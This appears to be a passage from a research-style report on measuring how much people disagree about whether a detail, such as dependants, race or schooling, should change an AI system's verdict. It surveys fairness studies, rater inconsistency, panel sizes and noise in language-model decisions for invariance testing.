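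The 31% is a maximum, and on some tasks both methods picked the same judge. In an earlier version of the paper, with eight models, the best forced-choice measure did nearly as well as response sets until *β* for people reached about 0.2 to 0.3. On the fluency of summaries, estimates of *β* for the models ranged from 0.1 to 0.53. But nobody measured *β* for the human raters, so the experiments show that forced choices can mislead a developer badly, but not how often they do.

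For this remedy, about 100 ratings in both formats were enough to estimate the missing quantities and choose judges almost as well as with full information. However, the experiments relied on the assumption that *β* was the same for every item in a task. That would be a poor assumption for a benchmark that varies both race and dependants, because people who would accept either answer about dependants may accept only one about race. A tester should estimate *β* separately for each kind of detail.

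### Separating mistakes from defensible answers

Response sets don't include a rater's reasons, and a rater who has misread the case may be quite sure of the wrong answer. *VariErr NLI* (2024), by Weber-Genzel and colleagues, addresses this by collecting explanations and checking them. Four annotators each worked through 500 items from the inference dataset ChaosNLI, giving every item one or more labels and explaining each label in a sentence. This produced 1,933 label-explanation pairs. Two months later, the same annotators, now blinded, judged whether the pooled pairs were valid.

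An annotator who rejects their own explanation for a label has in effect withdrawn the label, which suggests it was a mistake, though people also change their answers for no clear reason. If the annotator still accepts the explanation, the label is more likely to be defensible, even when the other three annotators chose differently.

The same procedure would work for relevance. Suppose four raters consider whether Anika's job as a nurse may affect the verdict on the Patel family's ritual:

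| | First answer and reason | On rereading all the reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Yes, a trained carer owes her relatives more of her time | Stands by it |
| Rater 2 | Yes, she is her father's nurse | Withdraws it, having misread the case |
| Rater 3 | No, family duties don't depend on one's job | Stands by it, but accepts Rater 1's reason too |
| Rater 4 | No, family duties don't depend on one's job | Stands by it and rejects Rater 1's reason |

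The original vote was two against two. One rater had made a mistake, another finds both answers reasonable, and Raters 1 and 4 firmly disagree.

The second round may also reveal more of each person's response set than allowing several labels does. The *VariErr* annotators could give more than one label from the start, but the totals imply that they did so in at most about 16% of the cases where they gave any label. People may accept an answer after reading a good reason for it that they would not have thought of themselves. This is also a weakness, because a rater persuaded by someone else's explanation is no longer reporting an independent opinion. The procedure also catches only mistakes that people recognise, so someone who holds a prejudice consistently will approve their own explanation.

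Later researchers have reused the dataset, which was called VEN in the 2025 LeWiDi competition. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats labels as measurements that contain error, and uses the two rounds to estimate how difficult each item is, how annotators consistently differ, and how they judge each other's answers. A tester would want the same estimates for relevance, since raters may split on a pair because it is hard for everyone or because some of them count almost any detail as relevant.

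### Ambiguity, missing context and conflicting values

The disagreement that remains after rereading can have several sources. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) builds on Aroyo and Welty's account of these sources. One source is an imprecise task. If a text begins "Berlin decided", annotators may label Berlin as a place or as an organisation until the guidelines specify how to treat a city that stands for a government. Another is missing context, since whether a reclaimed slur is hate speech depends on who wrote it. People also disagree about whether boomers can be targets of hate speech, even though the meaning of "I hate boomers" is clear. Khurana and colleagues call this *polyphony*, the existence of several valid perspectives on the same input.

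For a patient's dependants, the sources might look like this:

| Source | What raters disagree about | What the tester can do |
|---|---|---|
| Imprecise task | Whether "relevant" means worth mentioning or able to change the decision | Rewrite the question |
| Missing context | Whether anyone else can look after the children | State the fact, or write a version for each possibility |
| Conflicting values | Whether a hospital should favour parents at all | Keep the disagreement |

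A tester can check whether missing context caused a disagreement by supplying that context. Suppose ten raters split five to five on the original pair. If nine say the children should not count when the other parent is at home, and nine say they may count when there is nobody else, the raters mostly agreed but were imagining different families. If they still split five to five on both versions, the missing fact did not cause the disagreement, and a conflict of values becomes more likely.

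The sources of disagreement can also overlap. People may disagree about whether "Wow, they are such a great community" is sarcastic, and those who agree that it is may disagree about how bad that makes it. Khurana and colleagues looked at the experiments in 64 papers and found that the distinction between ambiguity and polyphony is still understudied. So although it is plausible that much disagreement comes from the question, and the hate speech experiment supports this for one task, there is little basis for estimating the percentage.

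### A wording for the relevance question

Guerdan and colleagues' first recommendation is to specify the task fully where possible. The usual yes-or-no question about relevance is far from that, because "yes" covers both people who think a detail may affect the verdict and people who think it must. A descriptive question that separates them could read:

> A hospital can treat only one of two patients today, and an AI system advises the doctors on which. Two versions of the case are identical except that in one, Person A has young children. We will use your answer to decide whether the system has made a mistake. What is your own view?
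>
> 1. The children *must not matter*. It would be a mistake for the advice to change because of them.
> 2. The children *may matter*. The advice could change because of them or stay the same, and neither would be a mistake.
> 3. The children *must matter*. It would be a mistake to give them no weight, even if the advice ends up the same.
> 4. I can't answer without a fact the case leaves out. (Please say which.)
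>
> Tick every answer you consider reasonable. Then mark the one you would choose if you could pick only one.

A rater who ticks only "may matter" is confident that the system has discretion, while one who also ticks "must not matter" thinks someone could reasonably deny it that discretion. The final mark keeps the data comparable with forced-choice studies because the share of raters who mark "must not matter" is an estimate of *q*. For a prescriptive version, the tester would replace "In your own view" with the hospital's rule.

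Separating "may" from "must" also reveals an error that invariance tests don't count, which is giving no weight to something that must matter. Suppose six raters in ten say that the children must not matter. If the other four say "may matter", nobody objects to a model that never flips. If they say "must matter", those four object to a model that gives the children no weight, even though its flip rate is zero. The verdicts alone can't show whether a model gave the children no weight, because it could weigh them properly and still reach the same verdict.

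The sentence about how the tester will use the answers is there because purpose affects judgment. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* describes a 2023 experiment by Aparna Balagopalan and colleagues in which people judged either whether an outfit fitted a description or whether it broke a dress code based on the same description. People were less willing to say that an outfit broke the code than that it had the prohibited features, perhaps because a violation has consequences for someone. Raters who don't know how the tester will use their answers have to guess, and may guess differently from one another.

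Nobody has yet tried this wording on test pairs. A pilot could include a change of jacket colour, which raters should mark "must not matter", and a fall in one patient's chance of success from 85% to 20%, which they should mark "must matter". If raters often get these wrong, the question is too complicated.

### Values inside the guidelines

A perspectivist can accept most of this and still object that guidelines may hide a choice of values. If raters apply the hospital's rule with 94% agreement, the benchmark will show almost no dispute about caregiving. People who think caregivers deserve priority still think so, but the tester has stopped asking for their opinion, and the choice of values is now built into the rule.

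Clarifying a case can have the same effect. A tester who adds that the other parent is at home resolves an ambiguity but also removes the case of a family with nobody else, which may be the one people disagree about. Response sets also depend on judgment, since somebody has to decide whether an answer that favours one race is reasonable. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* observes that researchers seldom state such limits. One could reasonably label a painting of a bird "painting" or "bird" but not "cat". The limits are much harder to draw for social norms.

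Röttger and colleagues concede part of the objection. They acknowledge that encoding one belief can exclude marginalised people, that guidelines never cover every case, and that raters' biases can persist despite explicit instructions. They reply that people can read and challenge a written rule. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* makes a similar point against majority voting, which also sets a standard but leaves it unwritten and therefore hard to contest. Both papers support having the tester write the rule down, whoever has the authority to decide what it says.

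The tester can also ask both questions about the same pair. Suppose 94% of raters say that the hospital's rule excludes caregiving, but only 55% say that caregiving should not count. A flip on that pair breaks the rule as almost all raters read it, even though 45% do not share the view behind it. The tester needs the prescriptive question, about what the rule says, to judge whether the model followed the hospital's instructions, and the descriptive question, about the raters' own views, to find out about that 45%.

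## How much people disagree about which features should matter

A tester cannot tell in advance how often people will disagree about whether a feature should matter, even when the question is clear. Several surveys have measured opinion on a similar question, whether a decision may depend on a defendant's schooling, a patient's children or the religion mentioned in a comment. Respondents nearly all agreed in some cases and split evenly in others.

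### Ten facts about a defendant

COMPAS is a commercial tool that some American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. It draws on a long questionnaire that covers charges and convictions but also school grades and friends. In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Redmiles and colleagues (2018) told respondents that judges in Florida were using such a program to help decide whom to release on bail. The respondents then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that it was fair to use each of ten kinds of information for that decision.

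The researchers surveyed 196 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a site where people do small tasks for pay, and 380 people whom a survey firm had recruited to resemble the US population. The table shows the MTurk results, with ratings of 5 to 7 counted as "fair" and 1 to 3 as "unfair". The remaining respondents were neutral.

| Information about the defendant | Fair to use | Unfair to use |
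|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 95% | 3% |
| Own criminal history | 94% | 3% |
| Substance abuse | 68% | 24% |
| Stability of job and housing | 62% | 29% |
| Personality | 46% | 44% |
| Attitudes to crime | 40% | 51% |
| Safety of the neighbourhood | 30% | 64% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% | 67% |
| Social life and free time | 23% | 70% |
| Education and behaviour at school | 21% | 71% |

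If "unfair to use" means that a feature should not affect the verdict, the last column estimates *q*. People came close to consensus on only two features, both of which they said the program may use. The highest *q* was 0.71, for schooling, so a tester who kept only the features that almost everyone calls irrelevant would keep none of these ten. The survey firm's sample, which was closer to the general population, agreed even less than the MTurk workers did.

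### Beliefs behind the judgments

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues suspected that people judge a feature by what they believe about its properties, and proposed eight properties that might matter. In a pilot survey, respondents gave relevance as a reason for 74% of their judgments, and more than 40% of judgments were based on whether a feature can be measured reliably or causes the outcome. Other reasons included privacy and whether a person can control the feature (people can't control whether their parents have been arrested, for example).

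"Relevance" has a narrower meaning here than in a relevance judgment. A respondent may believe that juvenile drug use is relevant to the risk of reoffending but too private to use. A relevance judgment therefore corresponds to the answer to the fairness question.

In the main survey, each respondent rated every feature on all eight properties and on fairness. The researchers then trained a simple statistical model to predict from a person's eight ratings of a feature whether that person would call it fair. The model predicted correctly 88% of the time for the MTurk sample and 87% for the other. Guessing the majority's opinion of each feature would have been correct about 72% of the time on MTurk. Using the property ratings reduced the errors there from 28% to 12%, which suggests that they account for somewhat more than half of the disagreement between individuals.

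A single model worked for most respondents, so people who disagreed about fairness seem to have weighed the properties in much the same way but held different beliefs about the features. If so, testers could use data to check some of those beliefs, such as whether school grades predict reoffending. But respondents disagreed most about causal claims, such as whether a feature results from belonging to a legally protected group, and those are hard to settle with data.

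The explanation is also partly circular, because saying that grades are relevant to a bail decision is close to saying that it is fair to use them. Each extra point for relevance multiplied the odds of a "fair" judgment by 2.47, compared with 1.29 for causing the outcome and 1.18 for being under the person's control.

In *The Role of Accuracy in Algorithmic Process Fairness Across Multiple Domains*, Albach (2021) studied how 2,157 MTurk workers judged fairness in six kinds of decision, including bail, loans, insurance rates and hospital care. People disagreed in all six. Relevance alone usually predicted their judgments better than the other seven properties together. Albach then replaced "relevant" with "increases accuracy", which is closer to a factual claim, and that property alone still predicted judgments better than the others combined, with some exceptions.

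So people who think a feature makes decisions more accurate tend to think it fair to use. Neither study shows which belief comes first. Dislike of using school grades may lead a respondent to deny that grades predict anything, and evidence that they do might then change neither view.

### Which way a feature should count

The bail surveys asked whether a feature may be used, but not what difference it should make. Chan, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2022), in *Which features of patients are morally relevant in ventilator triage?*, asked about both in Britain during the COVID-19 pandemic, with participants who matched the UK population in age and gender. In the first of two surveys, 525 people named features that doctors should and should not consider when there are too few ventilators. The feature they most often said doctors should ignore was race, named by 56%, followed by gender, named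 by 45%. Age was named by 81% as something to consider and by 19% as something to ignore.

In the second survey, 505 people rated 30 features on a scale from −3 (counts strongly against the patient) to +3 (counts strongly in favour). Zero meant the feature should not count, so the share of zeros directly estimates *q*.

| The patient… | Should count in favour | Should not count | Should count against |
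|---|---|---|---|
| has several dependants | 57% | 41% | 2% |
| is a health worker, but not with COVID patients | 45% | 53% | 2% |
| is disabled | 37% | 43% | 20% |
| is frail | 43% | 24% | 33% |
| is obese | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| has a low chance of survival | 28% | 21% | 51% |

A majority vote would label dependants relevant, although 41% of participants disagreed. The last row shows a different problem. Nearly four in five people wanted a low chance of survival to count, so *q* is only 0.21, but they disagreed about whether it should help or hurt the patient. If a model withdraws the ventilator when the patient's chances fall, 51% would presumably accept the change and 28% would say that it went the wrong way. The irrelevance share does not distinguish between these two groups. An average rating can also mislead. Obesity averaged 0.12, which looks like indifference, but half of the participants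 wanted it to count.

People came much closer to agreement on race and gender. More than 75% said it should make no difference whether a patient is female or belongs to a racial minority. Minority race still had an average rating of +0.40, so most of those who wanted it to count must have wanted it to favour the patient.

*Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) also shows that people's judgments depend on which groups an algorithm favours. The researchers gave 1,193 Americans a description of an algorithm that helped with either hiring or bail decisions. The algorithm either treated similar people alike whatever their group, favoured members of historically marginalised groups, or favoured members of historically privileged ones. Participants of every political leaning and race approved of equal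 treatment and generally condemned favouring the privileged.

Participants disagreed about algorithms that favour marginalised groups. In hiring, liberals trusted and supported such an algorithm more than conservatives did. In bail decisions, the political difference was not significant, but non-white participants rated the algorithm higher than white participants did. Lima and colleagues link the disagreement to beliefs about who is marginalised, since liberals named more groups when asked. Telling participants beforehand that hiring or bail decisions had been systematically unjust made no detectable difference.

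An invariance test that swaps a job applicant's race normally counts every flip as an error, whichever group it favours. Some raters would object only to flips that favour the historically privileged group. A tester can accommodate them by reporting flips in each direction separately.

### Whether a feature counts at all, and how much

Surveys with fixed answers cannot show what people mean when they say a feature should count. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 Americans about who should receive a donated kidney. Participants first discussed which features of a patient should matter, then chose between pairs of patients and explained their choices.

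Almost all of them volunteered that race, gender, religion and sexual orientation should not matter. Most also thought the number of hours a patient could work after the transplant should not matter. They disagreed about criminal records, obesity and past smoking or drinking. Some saw a history of drinking as a sign that the patient might not look after the kidney, some saw it as a reason to hold the patient responsible, and others thought it was in the past and should no longer count.

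Twelve participants gave reasons for counting dependants. Four, including one of the twelve, had objections or doubts, for example that it would be unfair to people without children. Those who would count dependants also disagreed about how to do it. Some cared only about young children. One would count whether a patient had any dependants but not how many, because the suffering would be enormous whether one child lost a parent or two did. For that participant, a test pair that gives a childless patient one child changes something relevant, but adding a second child does not.

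Another participant looked first at the years of life each patient would gain, and considered dependants only if the gains were close. In the closest version of the test by Gibson and colleagues, where the expected gains were 17 and 16.5 years, this person would probably let caregiving decide. If the gains were 17 and 5 years, caregiving would make no difference. Half of the 20 participants used a threshold or another rule that makes the same feature matter in some cases but not others. An irrelevance share therefore applies to a particular test pair, and a tester cannot safely ask once about "dependants" and apply the answer to every pair that changes them.

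People who agree that two features matter may still weigh them differently. In one comparison, patient A had a dependant and would gain ten years, while patient B had no dependants and would gain twenty. Twelve participants chose A and eight chose B. One who chose A reasoned that ten years could be the difference between leaving behind a child and leaving behind a young adult. Another found the choice very hard and chose B for the longer life. Asking only whether each feature matters would not have revealed this disagreement, since both participants could have said that dependants and years of life matter.

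Four participants changed their minds about a feature during the interview, including two who changed their minds about dependants when they had to give reasons. Twenty interviews are far too few to estimate how common any of these views is, but they show how much a yes-or-no answer can leave out.

### Fifteen hundred contentious comment pairs

In *Whose Preferences?*, Agis Lerner, Dorner and colleagues (2024) collected the largest set of relevance judgments on actual test pairs. They started with the pairs of online comments that Dorner and colleagues had used to test toxicity classifiers. After removing pairs whose two comments differed in meaning, they kept the 1,500 on which the original study's workers had disagreed most. They recruited 1,000 annotators, half from MTurk and half from Prolific, a similar site. Each judged 20 pairs, and every pair received at least ten judgments. The annotators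 chose among the original study's four answers, in simpler wording: deleting only one comment would be unfair, deleting the first would be more justifiable, deleting the second would be more justifiable, or deleting either one alone would be justifiable. They also predicted how the average American would answer.

To measure disagreement, the researchers used *unalikeability*:

*u* = 1 − Σ *p*²

where *p* is the share of annotators who gave each answer. If one draws two answers at random, putting the first back before drawing the second, *u* is the probability that they differ. Suppose that six of ten annotators choose the first answer, two the second, one the third and one the fourth:

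*u* = 1 − (0.6² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.58

With four options, *u* runs from 0, when everyone agrees, to 0.75, when the answers are evenly spread. It can change when *q* does not. If the four dissenters in the example had all chosen the second answer, *u* would fall to 0.48 and *q* would still be 0.6.

Among the original pairs with nine annotators, the median *u* was 0.198, the value when eight of nine agree. In the new data, it was 0.558 for annotators' own opinions and 0.481 for their predictions. The bail survey's question about personality, with answers grouped as fair, neutral or unfair, has a similar *u* of 0.585.

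The figure is high largely because of how the researchers chose the pairs, so it does not show how often people disagree about comments in general. In the original study, people judged different treatment unfair in at least 83% of answers, compared with about 56% among the MTurk annotators in the new study. Careless answers may also have contributed. In the first round of MTurk recruitment, the researchers could accept only 140 of 500 submissions, although they excluded the rest.

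Disagreement varies widely from pair to pair. Annotators agreed completely about a jibe that someone's complaint "made more sense in the original Russian" and a version that said "Chinese" instead. They were divided (*u* = 0.63) over a bitter comment about America that ended with "God bless America" in one version and "Allah bless America" in the other. When they predicted the average American's answer to that pair, *u* was only 0.14, so people who disagreed with one another still largely agreed about what the public thinks.

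Annotators usually believed that the average American shared their opinion. Their prediction matched their own answer from 73% of the time among LGBTQ+ annotators to 90% among those over 67. But predictions favoured equal treatment more often than personal opinions did, by about 63% to 56% on MTurk. On pairs like these, a tester who asks people what the average American thinks will therefore get a *q* about seven points higher than one who asks for their own view.

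Some annotators favoured equal treatment for reasons other than relevance. About 8.5% gave that answer for every pair, and many of them explained that they opposed deleting any comments. Opposing all deletion doesn't show whether someone thinks the group mentioned in a comment can affect how offensive it is. Asking about the classifier's rating without mentioning deletion would avoid this problem.

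### Disagreement between groups and within them

If disagreement followed politics, age or education, a tester could predict how a different panel would score the same model. Some of it does, though the differences are small. Agis Lerner and colleagues compared the odds that annotators would accept different treatment for the two comments:

| Compared groups | Odds ratio, own opinion | Odds ratio, predicted average American |
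|---|---|---|
| Aged 38 or over, against under 38 | 0.85 | 1.27 |
| Independents, against Democrats | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Republicans, against Democrats | 1.10 (not significant) | 1.13 |
| High school only, against a degree | 0.79 | 0.72 |

A ratio below 1 means that the first group was less willing to accept different treatment. If 44% of graduates' answers accepted it, a ratio of 0.79 would mean that 38% of answers from people with only a high school education did. The oddest result is that, by these figures, older annotators were more likely to want equal treatment themselves but less likely to expect it of the average American. The paper's text reports both effects in the opposite direction, but the table's odds ratios are explicit. The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks because the analysis treated about 20,000 answers as independent, although each person gave 20.

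Politics had a clearer effect on judgments about bail. In *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, Grgić-Hlača, Lima and colleagues (2022) asked 329 Americans how fair it was to use each of eight features, this time including race, gender and age. The average fairness rating rose by 0.24 points out of 7 with each step on a five-point scale from very liberal to very conservative, about one point between the extremes. The effect was strongest for crimes the defendant committed as a juvenile.

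All the political groups ranked the features in nearly the same order, with current charges and past offences near the top and age, gender and race at the bottom. On average, then, liberals and conservatives differ in how strict they are rather than in which features they object to most. List's theorem implies that majority votes are most likely to stay consistent with each other under this kind of disagreement. But the rankings are based on group averages, and individuals within a group may order the features quite differently.

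Other traits have less consistent effects. Education was linked to judgments about comments but had no significant effect on judgments about bail. Albach tested 56 features across the six kinds of decision and found a significant demographic difference for only five. So while politics shifts people's answers somewhat, most disagreement is between people of the same age, education and party. People's beliefs about a feature, such as whether it improves accuracy, predict their judgments well. But a tester has to ask about those beliefs and cannot infer them from demographic data.

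Agis Lerner and colleagues found similar evidence when they tried to use group differences in prediction. They trained separate language models on the answers of men, women, white annotators, Democrats and other groups. A model trained on one group's answers was often no better at predicting that group's answers than a model trained on another group's. For annotators aged 38 or over, the model trained on younger people scored 62.9% and the model trained on their own age group scored 59.1%, where 50% is chance.

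Letting the group models vote worked better than using one model trained on everybody. Across 24 combinations of gender, race, age and party, this ensemble was significantly more accurate for nine and significantly less accurate for none. For white independent women aged 38 or over, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 69.6%. The gain may have come from giving each group equal weight or simply from combining several models, which often beats using one. The researchers did not test a vote among models trained on the same data. Most of the older data lacked personal opinions, so the models predicted only what annotators expected the average American to think. The improvement is therefore not evidence that an ensemble captures each group's own views.

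### People missing from the samples

Most of these respondents were Americans who take surveys online. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 39 studies of what people consider fair in algorithms. Twenty-three took place in the United States, and only one each in South Korea and China. The British ventilator surveys suggest that the near-agreement on race and gender also exists outside the United States, but they do not show whether it extends beyond Western democracies.

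Online samples also differ from the national population. In the comment study, 53% of annotators were Democrats and 20.5% were Republicans. In the later bail survey, 60.5% of respondents had a degree, about twice the national share. A tester can give underrepresented groups more weight if they contain enough people. The comment study had only 12 non-binary annotators, and its combined data included only five non-white Republican women aged 38 or over.

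People with direct experience of a decision are scarce too, and they may judge it differently. About 48 respondents in the later bail survey had attended a bail hearing, even though the researchers had tried to recruit people with court experience. These respondents rated the use of juvenile records 0.7 to 0.8 points less fair than others did, nearly as large a gap as the one between the political extremes on the average feature. Defendants and their families would be a small part of any sample of the general public, so their views would hardly change its irrelevance share.

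## How much of the disagreement and the flipping is noise

In nearly all of these surveys, each person answered only once, so nobody checked whether someone who said a patient's dependants should not count would say the same a few days later. Some of the recorded disagreement may therefore come from people whose answers vary from day to day. Small panels add further error. Language models' answers also vary, so some would flip even if the tester changed nothing.

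### People who change their answers

The best evidence comes from choices about who should get a kidney. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) had participants make 60 choices between two patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the choices were repeated in every session, with the patients and their features reordered so that participants were less likely to recognise the repeats.

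The larger of their two studies analysed 52 people. On three easy cases, participants gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. In one of the three hard cases, Patient A would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependant and had waited longer, while Patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependants and would be able to work more. Participants chose Patient A 53% of the time, and on average they departed from their usual answer 13.6% of the time. In the other two hard cases, they did so 14.2% and 12.1% of the time. Only five of the 52 people answered each of the six cases the same way every time.

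In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues used a similar design with 404 people, who completed three to five sessions and saw each repeated case twice per session. People departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the features were evenly divided.

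A noise floor is the chance that two answers to the same case differ, so these percentages need to be converted. If everyone departs from their usual answer 14% of the time, two answers from the same person will differ 24% of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86, since either answer can come first). But a 14% average could also come from a group in which 28% of people choose at random and the rest always give the same answer. Two answers from the same person would then differ only 14% of the time on average. The noise floor for the hard kidney cases is therefore between about 14% and 24%.

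### Reconsideration or inattention

A changed answer can mean that a person thought again or that they weren't paying attention. Suppose two raters see the same case twice in each of three sessions:

| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | A, A | B, B | B, B |
| Rater 2 | A, B | B, B | B, A |

Rater 1 and Rater 2 each chose B four times out of six, so they are equally unstable by the measure above. But Rater 1 seems to have changed her mind once and kept her new answer, while Rater 2 contradicted himself within two of the sessions. Inattention should produce about as many contradictions within sessions as between them, whereas a lasting change of mind will mostly show up between sessions.

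Even a lasting change may not reflect better judgment. Keswani and colleagues found that the people with the most stable answers tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what they cared about, or they may have grown tired and started looking only at the feature they considered most important. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot distinguish these explanations, and that researchers also need people's reasons. (Asking raters to reread and confirm their own explanations, as the *VariErr* researchers did, is one way to get them.)

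Haste does not seem to be the main cause. In the hard case described above, answers that departed from a person's usual choice took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the rest. Misclicks probably explain little either, because participants had to confirm every choice and changed it less than 2% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues found that people's answers were least stable when their other choices implied that they gave the two patients nearly equal priority.

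Keswani and colleagues also found more instability in difficult decisions, and they argue that instability is therefore more than random noise. This is weak evidence, because random noise would produce the same pattern. A small random error is much more likely to change a close decision than a clear one.

All of this concerns verdicts, and no published study appears to have asked people twice whether the same detail should count. In the interviews about kidney allocation, four of the 20 participants changed their minds about a feature within a single conversation, but those interviews were designed to make people think. The nearest retest is in *Moral expansiveness short form*, which used a questionnaire about who deserves moral concern. The scores of 307 people correlated at 0.61 with their scores five weeks later, where 1 would mean everyone kept the same relative position. For verdicts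 on dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others, *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* reports a correlation of 0.66 from earlier research, after at least eight days. That figure compares each person's average over five dilemmas, which can stay the same while individual answers change. Neither correlation shows how often people would reverse a relevance judgment.

### How much of the disagreement this could explain

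The kidney data allow a rough estimate of how much of the disagreement about verdicts is noise. In the hard case, two different people who each answered once would disagree about 50% of the time (2 × 0.53 × 0.47). One person who answered twice would disagree with themselves 14% to 24% of the time. People's own inconsistency therefore accounts for between a quarter and a half of the disagreement, and lasting differences between people account for the rest. The other two hard cases give similar results.

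If relevance judgments are about as noisy, the errors would distort *q* most where people agree most. Suppose every rater gives the opposite of their considered view 10% of the time. Then

observed *q* = 0.9 × true *q* + 0.1 × (1 − true *q*)

A true *q* of 1 appears as 0.9, a true *q* of 0.9 as 0.82, and a true *q* of 0.6 as 0.58. One dissenter in ten may therefore be only noise, but noise at this level could not make a detail that everyone considers irrelevant look like a 60/40 dispute. A tester who knew the error rate could calculate the true *q* from the observed one, so it is worth asking some of the relevance questions twice to estimate that rate.

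### Panels of five and panels of forty

Even perfectly consistent raters give a poor estimate of *q* if there are only a few of them. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a panel's share and the population's, is

√(*q*(1 − *q*) / *n*)

for *n* randomly chosen raters. If the true *q* is 0.6, the standard error is 0.22 with five raters and 0.08 with 40. Getting it down to 0.05 takes 96.

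A panel of five returns the wrong majority when at most two of its members say "irrelevant":

0.4⁵ + 5 × 0.6 × 0.4⁴ + 10 × 0.6² × 0.4³ = 0.010 + 0.077 + 0.230 = 0.317

The majority label is wrong about 32% of the time. With 40 raters, it is wrong about 7% of the time and tied another 6%.

Keeping only unanimous pairs helps less than one might expect. If a benchmark contained 100 pairs with a true *q* of 0.6, five raters would, by luck, all call about eight of them "irrelevant" (0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08). Nine raters would all do so for about one.

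The errors average out over many pairs only if different people judge different pairs. In an extreme case, 60% of the population calls every detail irrelevant and 40% calls every detail relevant. If a tester recruits five new raters for each of 300 pairs, about a third of the majority labels will be wrong, but the average *q* over the whole benchmark will be accurate to within a point or two. If the same five people judge all 300 pairs, the average is no more accurate than it would be for one pair, and there is a 32% chance that every majority label is wrong. To score a model by each rater's own standard, a tester needs a complete panel, in which every rater judges every pair, so the panel has to be large.

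*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this overlap matters for comparing models. It resamples real human ratings to simulate two models, one that reproduces the raters' answers and one that does the same but with 30% of its answers altered at random. It then calculates how many ratings a statistical test needs to reliably detect that the first model is better.

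For the 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had all judged, scoring the models by accuracy against the majority required 5,000 ratings, best divided as 40 raters on each of 125 conversations. Measures that compare whole distributions required only 1,000, with 100 raters on each of ten conversations. In another dataset, raters had judged online comments in batches of 20. Accuracy seemed to require only 500 ratings there when the researchers ignored the batches, but 2,500 when they accounted for the same people judging every comment in a batch.

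The best panel size depends on the purpose. In that second dataset, one rater per comment was best for accuracy. For measures based on the distribution of answers, Pandita and colleagues generally found that dozens of raters per item worked best, whereas the usual practice is three to five. The imaginary models differed a great deal, so telling apart two models of nearly equal quality would take more ratings.

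Adding raters does not help if many of them share the same error, as could happen if they use AI to answer. Suppose 20% of a panel paste the question into a chatbot that always answers "should not count". A true *q* of 0.6 would then be measured as 0.68, however large the panel is. This is a particular problem here because the tester would be judging language models partly by the opinions of language models. Retesting might not expose these raters either, because a chatbot that repeats its answer looks like an unusually consistent person. Kilov and colleagues cite estimates that 30% to 90% of survey responses are compromised, but these cover all kinds of fraud, and it is unclear how many answers to relevance questions would come from AI.

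### Why two runs of a model differ

A language model normally chooses each word at random from a set of weighted options, so the same prompt can lead to different verdicts. Suppose it says "admit the patient" with probability *p*. Two independent runs differ if the first says "admit" and the second does not, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*), or the other way round, which has the same probability. The noise floor for that case is therefore

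2*p*(1 − *p*)

It is 2% when *p* is 0.99, 18% when *p* is 0.9 and 50% when *p* is 0.5.

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured this noise in AI agents that work through a medical case in several steps. They ran each of 16 invented cases ten times and compared six yes-or-no decisions across the runs. With the main model, Claude Haiku 4.5, two identical runs gave different answers on a decision 8.7% of the time on average. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for urging caution with a controlled drug, a decision for which the researchers had supplied no criteria. Most of the noise came from a few difficult decisions, and 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision came out the same in all ten runs. Across six models, the average rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

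Testers can reduce the noise by setting the model's temperature to zero, which makes it always choose the most probable next word. This eliminated the variation in three of four models the researchers ran on their own computer, but a model hosted by an outside company still gave different decisions in 2.3% of comparisons. Setting the temperature to zero also changes what the tester is measuring. If a detail moves the probability of "admit" from 0.49 to 0.51, a model at temperature zero will flip its decision every time, while the version people use would admit only slightly more often. Taking a majority vote over five runs removed 39% of the main model's noise, but it also changes the system under test.

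### Moral verdicts on 2,939 Reddit posts

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) has the largest comparison of flips with a noise floor on moral questions. It uses 2,939 Reddit posts from early 2025 about personal conflicts, like those in the study by Russo and colleagues. A model could blame the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one, or say that it needed more information.

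Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote 11 altered versions of each post:

- Three had a *surface edit*, which removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one.
- Two changed the point of view, by retelling the story either in the third person or in a more neutral first person.
- Six added or changed a remark that might sway the reader, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted".

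Two reviewers checked 100 of the altered posts and agreed that all of them kept the central conflict. Four models then judged every version, giving 129,156 verdicts. The researchers also ran each original post three times per model and used the most common of the three verdicts as the reference for counting flips. Their noise floor is the share of posts on which the three runs did not all agree.

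| Model | Flips after surface edits | Flips after change of point of view | Researchers' noise floor | Comparable noise floor (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 3.9% | 1.3–2.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 6.2% | 2.1–4.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 13.4% | 4.5–8.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 9.8% | 3.3–6.5% |
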